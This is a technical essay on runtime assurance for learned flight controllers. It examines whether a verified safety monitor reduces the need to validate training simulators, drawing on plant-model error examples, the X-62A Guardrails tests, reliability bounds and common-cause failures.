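Civil authorities have also looked at the idea. NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration sought research on alternatives to the usual ways of assuring airborne systems. One result, *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes*, applies a monitor to the flight and propulsion controls of a notional vertical take-off aircraft.

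The most explicit statement comes from Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, who set out how a monitor changes the case for a military aircraft's airworthiness. Without one, the case has the form

C and V, therefore P

where P is a safety property, such as staying inside a geofence, and C and V are the properties that engineers must verify for the controller and the vehicle. With a monitor it becomes

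C′ and R and V′, therefore P

where R stands for the properties of the monitor, and C′ and V′ are simpler sets of properties for the controller and the vehicle. The team then went through two sections of the US military's airworthiness criteria and found two criteria that a complex neural network could hardly meet directly but that this indirect argument could help to satisfy. One of them requires an evaluation of whether the software contributes to hazards. There the argument helps only with hazards that the monitor's constraints prevent.

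C′ is smaller than C, but it need not be empty. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues used a theorem prover to check a general proof that the simplex architecture is safe. Their monitor samples at intervals, so the proof must show that nothing the untrusted controller does between samples can break a limit or put the vehicle where the backup can't recover it. In their example of one drone following another, the follower's controller is a black box, but they assume that it keeps the drone's speed between a fixed minimum and maximum. That assumption needs evidence, and a speed limiter would be better evidence than the controller's record in simulation, because it would work however the controller had been trained.

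### From the controller to its simulator

All these arguments concern verifying a controller or its software, but they can extend to the training simulator because the simulator can affect the vehicle only through the controller it produces. If the vehicle is safe under every possible controller, it is safe under any controller that a flawed simulator could produce.

In *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024) come close to taking this step. Their controller trains in a simulator and then continues to learn on the real machine, with a verified backup ready to take over. They chose this design because attempts to make simulators more realistic always leave some gap with reality undiscovered. They claim the system is safe at every stage of learning, even if the learned controller never performs well.

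The step fails if the simulator can influence the vehicle by a second route, as it can in the drone system of Lazarus and colleagues. That system's switching rule was itself trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator. During training, the rule receives a penalty of 1 when the drone leaves the envelope and a smaller, adjustable penalty for opening the parachute. Its inputs are the drone's velocity, the wind, and the direction and distance of the nearest edge of the permitted area. The team made the rule a simple weighted sum so that people could inspect it, but inspection might not reveal weights that suit only the simulator's wind. If the simulated wind were too gentle, the rule might open the parachute too late. Such a system could use an autopilot that has not been formally verified, but it would need strong evidence that the simulator used to train the switching rule is accurate.

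A programme can open a second, less visible route by using the training simulator to set the monitor's safety buffers or to test the finished monitor. The airworthiness argument of Rowanhill and colleagues requires evidence that the models behind the monitor are adequate, and the evidence they list includes higher-fidelity simulation and checks of its validity. If the training simulator supplies this evidence, the programme has to validate the simulator for safety after all.

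Runtime assurance always depends on the accuracy of some model. Mao, Cai and Sha (2025), in *Real-DRL*, a later design by members of the same group, warn that the usual assumption of a safe backup becomes doubtful when the backup's model differs greatly from reality. Their proof requires the difference to stay below a fixed bound. They cannot guarantee this in conditions such as a snow squall, so they add a mechanism that estimates the difference as the machine moves and corrects for it. The proof depends on the accuracy of the backup's model rather than that of the training simulator.

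### Three meanings of "less credibility"

The conclusion that developers "need to show less" could mean that the simulator has a narrower intended use, that its errors have milder consequences, or that the programme can collect less validation data. The premises support some of these readings better than others.

The argument most clearly supports a narrower intended use. An accreditation could state that the simulator is acceptable for training a controller that will fly under a monitor, but not for showing that the aircraft avoids the ground. This is legitimate for any hazard that the monitor covers, since the safety claim then rests on the monitor. It also fits the existing rules, which accredit a simulation only for a stated use. But the programme would have to keep to the restriction and could not later offer a million crash-free simulated fights as evidence of safety. The DoD has a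 separate manual for simulations critical to the objectives of operational and live-fire testing (DoD, 2024). A simulator used purely for training would seem to fall outside it, until testers began to rely on the simulator's results.

The premises also support a lower consequence of error, but only for safety and only as far as the protection is reliable. When the monitor works, a simulator error that would have caused a crash causes an override instead. This reduced reliance earns a lower rating in the Navy's worksheet. The consequences for the mission are no milder and may be worse. A controller that wins its simulated fights by flying just above the altitude floor could lose them in the air, where the monitor keeps pulling it up. Developers can reduce this problem by also running the monitor during training, an option that *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural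 Network Control* mentions.

The premises do not show that a programme needs less validation data, which is probably the conclusion a programme manager would most like to draw. The programme can drop comparisons between simulator and reality that served only the safety claim. It still needs those that support claims about the mission, and it needs new data for the monitor, such as measurements of how much height the aircraft loses in a pull-up at different speeds and weights. Data are often scarce already. According to SURVICE, a defence engineering company, test data seldom cover everything people use a simulation for, and expert judgement often has to fill the gap.

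Runtime assurance should still reduce validation work in many cases. If safety depended on the training simulator, the simulator would have to be accurate in every situation that training might lead the controller into, including unforeseen ones. The monitor's plant model only has to predict the next control cycle and a fixed recovery manoeuvre. For an altitude floor, validating a model of a pull-up is much less work than validating a model of a dogfight. The reduction would be smaller for a hazard such as collision with a manoeuvring opponent, because the monitor would then also need a model of what the opponent can do.

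### A strong and a weak version

The strong version of the argument is that the training simulator needs no safety validation. The weak version is that it needs less, and that the reduction for each hazard depends on how reliable the protection against that hazard is.

The strong version requires premises 1 to 3 to hold without exception. If the monitor and backup fail in a small, fixed fraction of the cases where they are needed, a controller that needs them ten times as often will break a safety limit about ten times as often. The quality of the training simulator then matters for safety, because it affects how often the controller needs them. The weak version allows for such failures. It requires the premises to hold only for the hazards in question, and the programme must know roughly how often the controller will need the protection and how often the protection will fail.

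Hobbs and colleagues write that an assured monitor guarantees safety for all time, regardless of the main controller, but also that runtime assurance is no substitute for "some level of confidence" in that controller's safety. The two statements are compatible because the guarantee no longer holds when the real system deviates significantly from its model. Applied to simulators, their position supports the weak version of the argument. So does the airworthiness argument of Rowanhill and colleagues, which covers only some hazards and still requires some evidence about the controller.

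The closest thing to a defence of the strong version uses no monitor. "Simulation quality does not affect the safety guarantee", write Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*. Their method assumes that a safe controller is already operating in the real world and that developers have trained a replacement in simulation. Before the replacement ever acts, a statistical test estimates how it would behave from recordings of the existing controller. Both controllers choose their actions with some randomness, so each recorded sequence of actions gets the weight

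w = (p₁/q₁) × (p₂/q₂) × … × (pₜ/qₜ)

where q is the probability with which the existing controller chose each action and p is the probability with which the replacement would have chosen it. If the replacement is twice as likely to produce a sequence, any safety cost in that sequence counts double. The test approves the replacement only when a cautious upper estimate of its average cost is below a set limit.

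A poor simulator cannot make this test more likely to approve an unsafe controller. It produces replacement controllers that fail or pass by a smaller margin, which takes more real data to confirm. When costs vary greatly from one run to the next, halving the margin roughly quadruples the data needed. In three simulated benchmark tasks with deliberately over-optimistic training simulators, the method stayed within its target of at most a 10% chance of ever deploying an unsafe controller.

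The result shows that a safety guarantee can be independent of the training simulator if real data take the simulator's place. But the conditions would be hard to meet in air combat. A new kind of aircraft may have no safe controller to learn from, and an opponent who changes tactics would violate the method's assumption that the environment stays the same. "Safe" also has a weaker meaning here than for a monitor. The test limits an average cost, so a controller that very occasionally flew into the ground could still pass.

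## The models inside the safety envelope

The proof behind the simplex architecture applies to the vehicle as the plant model describes it. The first premise of the argument is that the guarantee also holds for the real vehicle, which a proof about the model cannot establish. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that a safety proof covers a real system only to the extent that the model describes it adequately.

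The guarantee carries over only if the plant model, the backup controller's performance, the bound on the response delay and the monitor's estimates of the vehicle's state are all accurate enough. Each needs its own evidence, so part of the burden of proof moves to the monitor.

Other types of monitor have the same problem. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three methods that rely on a backup manoeuvre, and all three need a model to work out when that manoeuvre can still recover the vehicle.

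### Errors in the pull-up example

In the earlier example of a descent at 100 m/s, the monitor acted 220 m above the altitude floor, which allowed 50 m for the delay and 170 m for a pull-up at a net 3 g. Suppose the real aircraft manages only 2.5 g (24.5 m/s²), perhaps because it is heavier than the model assumes. The height lost in the pull-up is then

100² / (2 × 24.5) ≈ 204 m

The aircraft has 170 m left when it starts to pull up, so it drops 34 m below the floor even though the monitor worked as designed.

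The error builds up during the manoeuvre. After 3.4 seconds, when the plant model predicts level flight, the real aircraft is 28 m lower than predicted and still descending at 17 m/s. It loses another 6 m before it levels off. Faster dives need longer pull-ups, so the error grows with speed. At 200 m/s the same shortfall would take the aircraft 136 m below the floor.

Errors in the other assumptions have similar effects. For the 100 m/s dive, this table gives the distance below the floor that each error would cause by itself:

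| Assumption | Error | Distance below floor | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of pull-up | 2.5 g instead of 3 g | 34 m | Test pull-ups at different speeds and weights |
| Delay | 0.7 s instead of 0.5 s | 20 m | Timing of computer and actuators under full load |
| Measured descent speed | 95 m/s instead of 100 m/s | 19 m | Calibration of speed sensors |
| Measured altitude | 15 m too high | 15 m | Calibration of altimeter |

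An aircraft with all four errors would end up 88 m below the floor, and the sensor errors might mislead its learned controller as well.

Researchers have reproduced this kind of failure in simulations of more complicated vehicles. In *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions*, Daş, van Wijk and colleagues (2026) simulated a quadrotor about 59% heavier than in its plant model. A standard filter intervened too late, and the quadrotor dropped below its minimum height. In *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, van Wijk, Coogan and colleagues (2024) simulated a spacecraft that had to keep its rotation below 1 radian per second. The standard filter broke the limit several times under an unmodelled disturbance of up to 0.1 radians per second squared. The test was harsh because the spacecraft's own controls could produce only about 0.08 radians per second squared on two of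 its three axes.

### What a safety margin costs

Designers can allow for such errors by making the monitor act earlier. Suppose they know that the pull-up will reach at least 2.5 g, the delay will not exceed 0.7 seconds, the altimeter will read at most 15 m too high and the speed sensor at most 5 m/s too low. At a measured descent speed of v, the monitor must then act at a measured height of

0.7(v + 5) + (v + 5)² / (2 × 24.5) + 15

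| Measured descent speed | Height without margins | Height with margins | Acts early by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m/s | 67 m | 115 m | 1.0 s |
| 100 m/s | 220 m | 314 m | 0.9 s |
| 150 m/s | 457 m | 614 m | 1.0 s |
| 200 m/s | 780 m | 1,016 m | 1.2 s |

The last column gives the time between the monitor's intervention and the last moment at which an aircraft without these errors could still recover. All four values are below 1.5 seconds, the point at which the developers of Auto GCAS found that a recovery becomes a nuisance, so this aircraft could use these margins without causing nuisance recoveries.

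If poorer data meant the designers could rely on only 2 g, the monitor would act 1.5 seconds early at 100 m/s and 2.3 seconds early at 200 m/s. Test pull-ups that raised the guaranteed figure to 2.5 g would give the learned controller more airspace without changing the aircraft.

The safety margin must be wider when the backup manoeuvre needs more room. Slagel and colleagues consider a fixed-wing aircraft that must stay inside a circular airspace. The untrusted controller may fly it in an inner circle, and the backup turns it back towards the centre if it enters the surrounding ring. The ring's width is d + 2R, where d is the distance flown between two of the monitor's checks and R is the largest turning radius. A jet flying at 200 m/s and banked at 60 degrees has a turning radius of about 2.4 km, so the ring would be about 4.7 km wide. In an airspace of 20 km radius, a learned controller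 could use 58% of the area. If the designers could count on only 55 degrees of bank, that share would fall to 51%. Slagel and colleagues call their bound generous, and a better-designed backup would need less room.

The team also discovered a timing requirement, but only when it tried to complete the proof. In the example of one drone following another, the interval between checks must not exceed the time the follower needs to brake from its highest to its lowest speed.

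For more complicated vehicles, engineers may not have a simple formula for the height lost. Van Wijk and colleagues use a general bound. If the unmodelled disturbance is at most ξ, and L limits how quickly neighbouring paths can separate, the real and predicted states differ after T seconds by at most

(ξ / L) · (e^(LT) − 1)

The bound is easy to apply but can be very cautious. For the pull-up, with an error of up to 0.5 g, L equal to 1 per second and T equal to 3.4 seconds, the bound is about 140 m, but the actual error in height is 28 m. The bound grows exponentially with T, so predicting further ahead eventually does more harm than good. In one of van Wijk and colleagues' examples, the safety envelope first grew as the prediction became longer and then began to shrink. A tighter bound applies if the backup controller damps out errors, as it did in the spacecraft simulation. With that bound,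 the filter kept the spacecraft within its limit.

A monitor can also reduce its margins by learning about the vehicle in flight. *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2025) estimates the unknown disturbance and keeps a margin for the remaining error in the predicted backup path. Daş and colleagues estimate physical quantities such as mass. Their filter starts with wide margins and narrows them as the estimates improve. It kept the overweight quadrotor above its minimum height. Engineers must still supply correct upper and lower bounds for each quantity before take-off.

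### The Guardrails flight tests

Guardrails, the filter that blends a pilot's commands with those of a backup controller, flew on the X-62A between 9 and 20 September 2024. The developers and the US Air Force Test Pilot School completed 14 test points in five flights, and *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* reported the results in 2026. A human pilot, not a learned controller, gave the commands and deliberately tried to break the limits. This is a reasonable way to test a monitor whose proof covers any command, but a pilot can try far fewer combinations of commands than a network that issues dozens per second.

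The plant model has eight state variables: the roll, pitch and yaw angles, the north and east positions, the altitude, the roll rate and the load factor, which is the number of g that the pilot feels. It treats the jet as a point mass that always flies exactly where its nose points. It leaves out wind. It also has no equation for airspeed, so it cannot predict how much speed the jet loses in a hard turn. The load factor N follows the commanded value u with a simple lag:

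dN/dt = (u − N) / τ_N

where τ_N is a time constant. In this model the load factor never overshoots the command, so the team enforced the load-factor limits simply by capping the command.

For the other limits, the backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn in whichever direction was shorter. The filter predicted this turn from the current state and calculated h, the smallest remaining margin to any limit along the path. It then gave the backup's command a weight of

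λ = e^(−βh)

and the pilot's command a weight of 1 − λ, where β is a constant that the designers choose. The backup takes over completely when no margin is left.

In the altitude test, the floor was 18,700 feet and the ceiling 22,700 feet. The pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and dive through the floor, but the aircraft stayed between them. The weight λ remained below 1, so the pilot always kept some control. In the first geofence test, he flew straight at the boundary until Guardrails turned the jet parallel to it, then commanded hard rolls towards it for about 25 seconds without crossing. The longest test lasted ten minutes and combined a geofence, an altitude floor and load-factor limits. The aircraft stayed within its permitted airspace despite repeated attempts to leave it.

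The commanded load factor stayed within its limits of 0.2 and 4 g, but the measured load factor went outside them by fractions of a g because the real actuators behave in a more complicated way than the simple lag. The team says that a margin or a better actuator model would fix this. Even so, the aircraft broke a limit that, according to the plant model, it could not break. The team counts all 14 test points as successes, so its definition of success evidently did not require every limit to hold exactly.

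The paper reports two other weaknesses. The guardrails activated relatively far from the altitude floor, and the aircraft bounced gently up and down while the pilot kept pushing against the altitude limits. The team could have reduced the bouncing by taking more control away from the pilot, but chose not to. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) develops an alternative filter and compares it with a blended one on a simulated aircraft at a geofence.

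Early activation may have helped the altitude limits hold, because a filter that acts early leaves spare height to absorb errors in the plant model. It is unclear from the flights how much of the success came from this margin and how much from an accurate model. The team will need to test the altitude limits again if it tunes the filter to act later, as the paper proposes.

The jet also lost speed rapidly in some tests, and the team suggests future limits on pitch and angle of attack to prevent this. The plant model cannot predict the loss because it has no airspeed equation. The lift a wing can produce grows with the square of airspeed, so a 20% loss of speed reduces the maximum load factor by 36%. An aircraft that could pull at most 5 g before the loss could pull only 3.2 g after it. A level turn at 75 degrees of bank, which the jet reached in one test, requires 3.9 g, so the aircraft would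 sink in that turn while the model still predicted level flight. This did not cause the jet to break an altitude limit in the tests, but it might in a long fight near the floor.

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of safety methods for learned models of the environment, argues that different kinds of guarantee should not all be called "safe" without qualification. Some are formal proofs about a simplified model, some hold for any disturbance up to a stated size, and some rest on hardware tests. Guardrails has a formal proof for a point mass and 14 test points on a real jet. The team relies on theory about simplified models that engineers have already used on drones and legged robots to connect the two. A measured bound on how far this jet departs from its plant model would be more direct evidence.

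### Monitors built from simulated flights

The Guardrails team tuned the backup turn using extensive simulations and pilots' feedback on how it felt. A flawed simulator could have produced a poor turn, but flying the turn would have exposed the problem. The simulator's accuracy matters more when the monitor's guarantee itself comes from simulated flights.

Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, built a monitor to warn test pilots that a manoeuvre is about to become unsafe. The manoeuvre is a second of rudder in one direction followed by a second in the other, and it counts as unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g. Because nobody knows the aircraft's exact characteristics before the flight, the team repeatedly drew them at random from a plausible range and simulated the manoeuvre until it had collected 50 unsafe flights. The monitor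 predicts the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead and calculates a score, which is low if the prediction looks more like the unsafe flights than the safe ones.

Conformal prediction, a statistical method, sets the warning threshold. If a new unsafe flight comes from the same source as the 50 earlier ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. If the monitor warns whenever a score is no higher than the 46th lowest of the earlier scores, it misses the new flight only when that flight's score takes one of the five highest places, a probability of 5/51, or about 10%. In tests on 500 further simulated flights, the miss rate stayed below the chosen bound.

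This guarantee assumes that the real aircraft is another random draw from the simulated range. If the real rudder is more powerful than any in that range, the 10% figure no longer applies. The method also needs many simulated failures to support a strong claim. With 50 failures, it cannot guarantee a miss rate below 1/51, or about 2%, and guaranteeing a rate of one in a million would take almost a million failures. Feldman and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept, and the monitor has not yet warned a pilot in a real aircraft.

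The learned parachute rule of Lazarus and colleagues has a similar dependence. The team trained and tested it in a single simulator with more than 250 variables. They set the random winds so that an unprotected drone left its permitted area in about a quarter of flights. In those winds, the learned rule consistently outperformed one that opened the parachute at a fixed distance from the boundary.

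A programme that used either method would have to accredit the monitor's simulator for a safety purpose. This would be a modest task for Feldman and colleagues' flight model, because it is linear and tracks only sideslip, roll rate and yaw rate.

### When a small model is easier to validate

Defenders of runtime assurance can accept all of this and still argue that the exchange is worthwhile, because a small model of a vehicle near its limits is easier to validate than a simulation of a whole battle. Lazarus and colleagues postulate a version of this, that predicting whether an aircraft will stay safe for a short time is far simpler than flying it along a planned route. They do not test the postulate, but it is even more plausible when the comparison is with simulating a battle that includes opponents, sensors and weapons.

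One reason to believe the reply is that the unknowns in a plant model are mostly physical. Engineers can get cautious ranges for quantities such as mass, inertia and damping from measurements, specifications or physical limits, as Daş and colleagues point out, but no specification gives the range of an enemy pilot's tactics.

Testers can also fly the exact manoeuvre that the model has to predict, and they can do so safely by setting an imaginary floor high above the ground, as the Guardrails team did at 18,700 feet. Unlike the situations in a dogfight, the conditions to test can be listed. Five speeds, three weights and three altitudes make 45 combinations, so ten pull-ups at each would take 450 manoeuvres.

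The plant model can also err safely in one direction. If it underestimates how sharply the aircraft can pull up, the monitor acts too early and the learned controller loses some airspace, but the aircraft stays safe. Designers can therefore choose a pessimistic value when they are unsure. A training simulator has no equivalent safe choice, because errors in either direction can cause the controller it trains to lose fights.

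The reply is weaker if the backup manoeuvre takes the vehicle close to its physical limits, where simple models tend to be least accurate and data are hard to collect. Feldman and colleagues note that test flights are risky because an aircraft's behaviour is uncertain, especially near its performance limits. The Guardrails model sets the angle of attack to zero, so it cannot represent a stall. Designers can choose a gentler backup that stays within well-measured conditions, but it will need more room.

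The measurements must also cover the vehicle as it will be in combat. A heavy weapons load, ice on the wings or battle damage could each weaken the pull-up, and the effects of battle damage are hard to measure in advance. As in a training simulator, good average accuracy is not enough, because a learned controller that wins by flying low will spend much of its time at the boundary of the envelope.

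The reply therefore succeeds for limits such as an altitude floor or a geofence, if testers can repeatedly fly the vehicle through its backup manoeuvre in every configuration it will use. It is much less convincing for a new aircraft with little flight data, because its developers would have to take the plant model from a simulation as well.

### What verified monitor software proves

Even with a correct envelope, a monitor can fail if its software contains a mistake. In *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025) distinguish between validating and verifying such software. Their tool, CopilotVerifier, addresses only verification, which here means showing that the code does what the monitor's specification requires.

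CopilotVerifier works with Copilot, a language that NASA uses to write monitors for experimental vehicles. An engineer specifies the conditions for an alarm, and a compiler translates the specification into a C program. CopilotVerifier first proves that the specification and the C program start in matching states. It then proves that if their states match before a step, both raise the same alarms during the step and their states match afterwards. By induction, the two behave identically for any sequence of inputs.

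Such proofs catch real mistakes. While developing the tool, the team found several bugs in the Copilot compiler, including unsafe uses of memory. In one case, the translated program gave the sign of zero as 1 instead of 0. A bug like this could make a correctly designed monitor miss an alarm.

The proof has technical limits. It relies on the ordinary C compiler and on the tool's own models of the two languages. It covers the program compiled without optimisations, though users may switch them on for the version that flies. For calculations with decimal numbers, the tool normally checks that both programs perform the same operations in the same order, but not how rounding affects the result. Timing needs separate evidence. When NASA's Langley Research Center flew verified monitors on drones, it relied on randomised tests and measurements to show that they ran within bounded time and memory.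 A monitor that must reliably respond within half a second would need such evidence too.

The more important limit is that the proof takes the specification as given. Scott and colleagues verified a monitor that raises an alarm when a drone comes too close to another aircraft. The distances and times that count as too close are inputs to the program, and the proof is equally valid if someone sets them far too low. Similarly, a tool could prove that the pull-up monitor evaluates vτ + v²/(2a) correctly in every cycle, but an engineer still has to supply a. If that value is 3 g and the aircraft can manage only 2.5 g, the verified monitor will let the aircraft drop 34 m below the floor.

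A method called ModelPlex addresses part of this gap. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, it generates monitors and proofs that they are correct. The monitors check the untrusted controller's decisions and whether the vehicle is still moving as the model predicts. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to vehicles whose sensors reveal only part of their state.

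These checks can detect an error only once it affects the vehicle's motion. A wrong value for mass may show up in ordinary flight, in time for the monitor to act, but a weak pull-up may not show up until the recovery has begun, when the aircraft has 170 m of height left and needs 204 m. One remedy would be to fly a full-strength pull-up at a safe height early in each mission and adjust the envelope to the result.

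## How often the monitor is needed and how often it fails

Even with an accurate plant model, a monitor will sometimes fail, for instance because a sensor freezes or the monitor's software has a bug. The argument's second premise can hold despite such failures only if they are rare, they do not coincide with the learned controller's failures, and the monitor is not needed too often.

### Demands and accidents

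A demand is an occasion on which the monitor must intervene to prevent a broken safety limit. If the monitor and backup controller fail on a fixed share of demands, and every broken limit counts as an accident, then

accident rate = demand rate × probability of failure on demand

Suppose a learned controller causes one demand every 10 flight hours and the protection fails on 1 demand in 10,000. There will then be one accident every 100,000 hours. If a worse training simulator produces a controller that causes ten demands an hour, the same protection results in one accident every 1,000 hours. To restore the old rate, the protection would have to fail 100 times less often, on only 1 demand in a million.

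Tests of the protection would also have to be 100 times longer. If the protection fails with probability p on each demand, the chance of seeing no failure in n demands is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). That chance drops to 5% when np reaches 3. Testers who see no failure in n demands can therefore be 95% confident that p is at most 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Demand rate | Probability of failure on demand | Accident rate | Failure-free demands needed to show it |
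|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 hours | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 30,000 |
| 10 an hour | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 hours | 30,000 |
| 10 an hour | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 3,000,000 |

Waiting for these demands to arise in normal flying would take 300,000 hours with either controller, so testers would have to stage them. At three minutes each, 30,000 staged demands take 1,500 flight hours and 3 million take 150,000. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider such testing credible down to a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000, provided that the test cases occur in the same proportions as in real operation and testers can reliably tell whether the system handled each one correctly. A programme with the worse controller could not show by testing alone that its monitor is reliable enough.

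The demand rate is much easier to measure. By the same rule, 30 flight hours without a demand show with 95% confidence that the controller causes at most one demand per 10 hours on average, provided the flights resemble its real missions. Without those flights, the training simulator is the programme's only evidence of how often the monitor will have to act, and safety again depends on the simulator's credibility.

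### A monitor that may be perfect

The calculation above assumes the protection is equally likely to fail on every demand, which suits a sensor that drops out at random. Design flaws are different because a monitor either has one or does not. Littlewood and Rushby use this fact to combine evidence about a complex system with evidence about a simple one.

Littlewood and Rushby's work grew out of the safety assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two systems can shut the reactor down. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was faultless, so the system was required to fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that its designers might claim it has no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby call such a system "possibly perfect".

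Multiplying the failure probabilities of two ordinary systems underestimates how often both fail at once, because a situation hard enough to make the first system fail is more likely to make the second fail too. If each fails once in 1,000 times, both will fail at once more often than once in a million.

Multiplication does work if one of the systems may be perfect. Let p_A be the probability that the complex system fails in a randomly chosen dangerous situation, and p_B the probability that the simple system has any flaw at all. The pair can fail only if the complex system fails and the simple one is flawed. Littlewood and Rushby pessimistically assume that a flawed simple system fails every time the complex one does. Whether the simple system has a flaw is a fixed fact that does not vary from one situation to the next. Once the two probabilities are known, a failure of the complex system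 therefore reveals nothing about it, and

probability that both fail ≤ p_A × p_B

In practice, assessors have to estimate both numbers, and a single misunderstanding of the requirements could spoil both systems. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for the probability of such a shared fault:

probability that both fail ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

where P_A and P_B are the assessors' estimates. In their worked case, C is 1 in 100,000, P_A is 1 in 1,000 and P_B is 1 in 100. The product is 1 in 100,000, and the total is about 2 in 100,000. If engineers improved both systems to 1 in 10,000, the product would shrink to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000 because of C. British nuclear guidance recommends that assessors never claim a lower probability than that for shared faults.

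For an aircraft, the dangerous situation might be any descent that has to end in a pull-up. Suppose there are 100 of these an hour. A learned controller that misses 1 pull-up in 1,000 causes one demand on the monitor every 10 hours, and a controller that misses 1 in 10 causes ten an hour. If the programme has no evidence about the controller, it must assume that the controller misses every pull-up, so P_A is 1 and the bound becomes C plus the chance that the monitor is flawed. In the worked case, this raises the bound from about 2 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100.

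One can still make a good case for ignoring the training simulator entirely. A perfect monitor never fails, so the chance that a design flaw ever causes an accident is at most P_B, however many demands there are. If P_B were 1 in 10,000, a programme might accept that risk and disregard the demand rate. Littlewood and Rushby considered values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for a simple, thoroughly verified system, though they conceded that nobody yet had experience assessing such probabilities.

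The reply does not cover sensor and hardware failures, which Littlewood and Rushby leave out for simplicity. These failures could cause an accident on any demand. The whole fleet would also run the same monitor software, so if it did have a flaw, every aircraft would have it, and the demand rate would determine how soon the first one crashed.

Littlewood and Rushby also analyse an arrangement closer to runtime assurance, in which a complex system runs continuously and a simple monitor watches for its failures. The bound is then a rate:

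accident rate ≤ M + F × P_B

F is the rate at which the complex system fails, which corresponds to the demand rate, and M is the rate of accidents caused by parts that the system and its monitor share. Their monitor only raises an alarm and leaves the response to the rest of the aircraft, so for a vehicle, P_B must also include failures of the backup controller. If P_B is 1 in 1,000 and there is one demand every 10 hours, the second term is one accident in 10,000 hours. With ten demands an hour, it is one in 100 hours.

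These figures are pessimistic because they assume that a flawed monitor misses every demand. Tests can show that even a flawed monitor would miss few of them. The 1 in 10,000 in the first example could be the product of a 1 in 100 chance that the monitor is flawed and a 1 in 100 chance that a flawed monitor misses a given demand.

A programme will not be certain of any of these numbers. *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, by Littlewood and Povyakalo, addresses that doubt with a rule that Littlewood and Rushby summarise as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose engineers are 95% confident that there is at most one demand in 10 hours, and 90% confident that the protection misses at most 1 in 10,000. The chance that either claim is wrong is at most 15%, so they can be 85% confident of at most one accident in 100,000 hours.

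### Common cause failures

In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London ran out of fuel while other tanks still held plenty of fuel. The healthier of two fuel computers was supposed to command the pumps, but the one selected had a fault that kept its commands from reaching them. A separate device measured the low fuel level, but the warning computer was designed to ignore that device unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby attribute both failures to one mistaken idea about how to judge a computer's health. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

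This was a common cause failure, in which one fault disables both a system and its protection. It counts toward M in the bound above, and improving the monitor's own software does not change M.

Shared sensors are the most obvious common cause in a vehicle. An altimeter that reads too high lets the learned controller fly too low and also makes the monitor wait too long to intervene. Separate sensors help, but the software that estimates the vehicle's state from their readings also has to be separate. Littlewood and Rushby cite the 2008 accident of an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia. A poor algorithm for removing spikes from angle-of-attack readings caused the accident, and the algorithm had no independently designed backup software.

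A monitor can also misinterpret correct readings. In 1997 an Airbus A300 flying as American Airlines Flight 903 stalled repeatedly and rolled faster than 40 degrees a second. A monitor was programmed to treat such roll rates as impossible and attribute them to a failed data bus, so it reset the bus. The pilots' main instruments went blank for a while as the crew tried to recover. The monitor had worked as specified, so verifying its code would not have prevented this.

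The training simulator becomes a common cause if engineers also take the monitor's plant model from it. Suppose both assume the 3 g pull-up of the earlier example when the jet really manages 2.5 g. The learned controller then learns to dive at 100 m/s until it is 220 m above the altitude floor, and the monitor does not intervene before that point. The real jet needs 254 m to pull up, so the same error creates the demand and makes the monitor act too late. The monitor fails on almost all such demands, however well it performed in tests in the same simulator.

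Some recent methods train the safety components and the main controller on the same experience by design. *FAITH* (2026) describes a system whose backup controller and safety filter are neural networks that learn from stored experience of the main controller's training runs. If those runs take place in a flawed simulator, its errors can affect all three.

Test aircraft have extra layers of protection. In their hazard analysis of a neural network flying a wingman aircraft, Hobbs and colleagues treat common causes as a separate category. Their test aircraft has safety trips, which automatically disconnect both the network and its monitor when the aircraft reaches a preset limit. It also carries a safety pilot, and the plan allows flights only by day and in clear weather. A pilot who can see the other aircraft does not depend on the monitor's estimate of its position. An uncrewed aircraft has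 no safety pilot, so a good safety record on a crewed test aircraft is weaker evidence of how well the monitor works alone.

### A safer controller can make the vehicle less safe

Multiplying the demand rate by the monitor's probability of failure is valid only if both figures describe the same demands. A team that retrains the learned controller therefore can't just multiply the new demand rate by the probability of failure it measured with the old controller. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, call this shortcut "illusory", because the new controller makes different mistakes and the monitor may be worse at catching them.

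They tested this with a simulated car driven by a neural network. A separate monitor used laser measurements to detect obstacles and brake. They saved five versions of the network during training and drove each through 2,400 scenarios that varied in route, traffic and random events. They recorded every crash, replayed the same drive with the monitor braking in the last two seconds, and counted how many crashes it prevented.

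The second and fifth versions show the problem most clearly when the number of other vehicles is doubled:

| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of crashes the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

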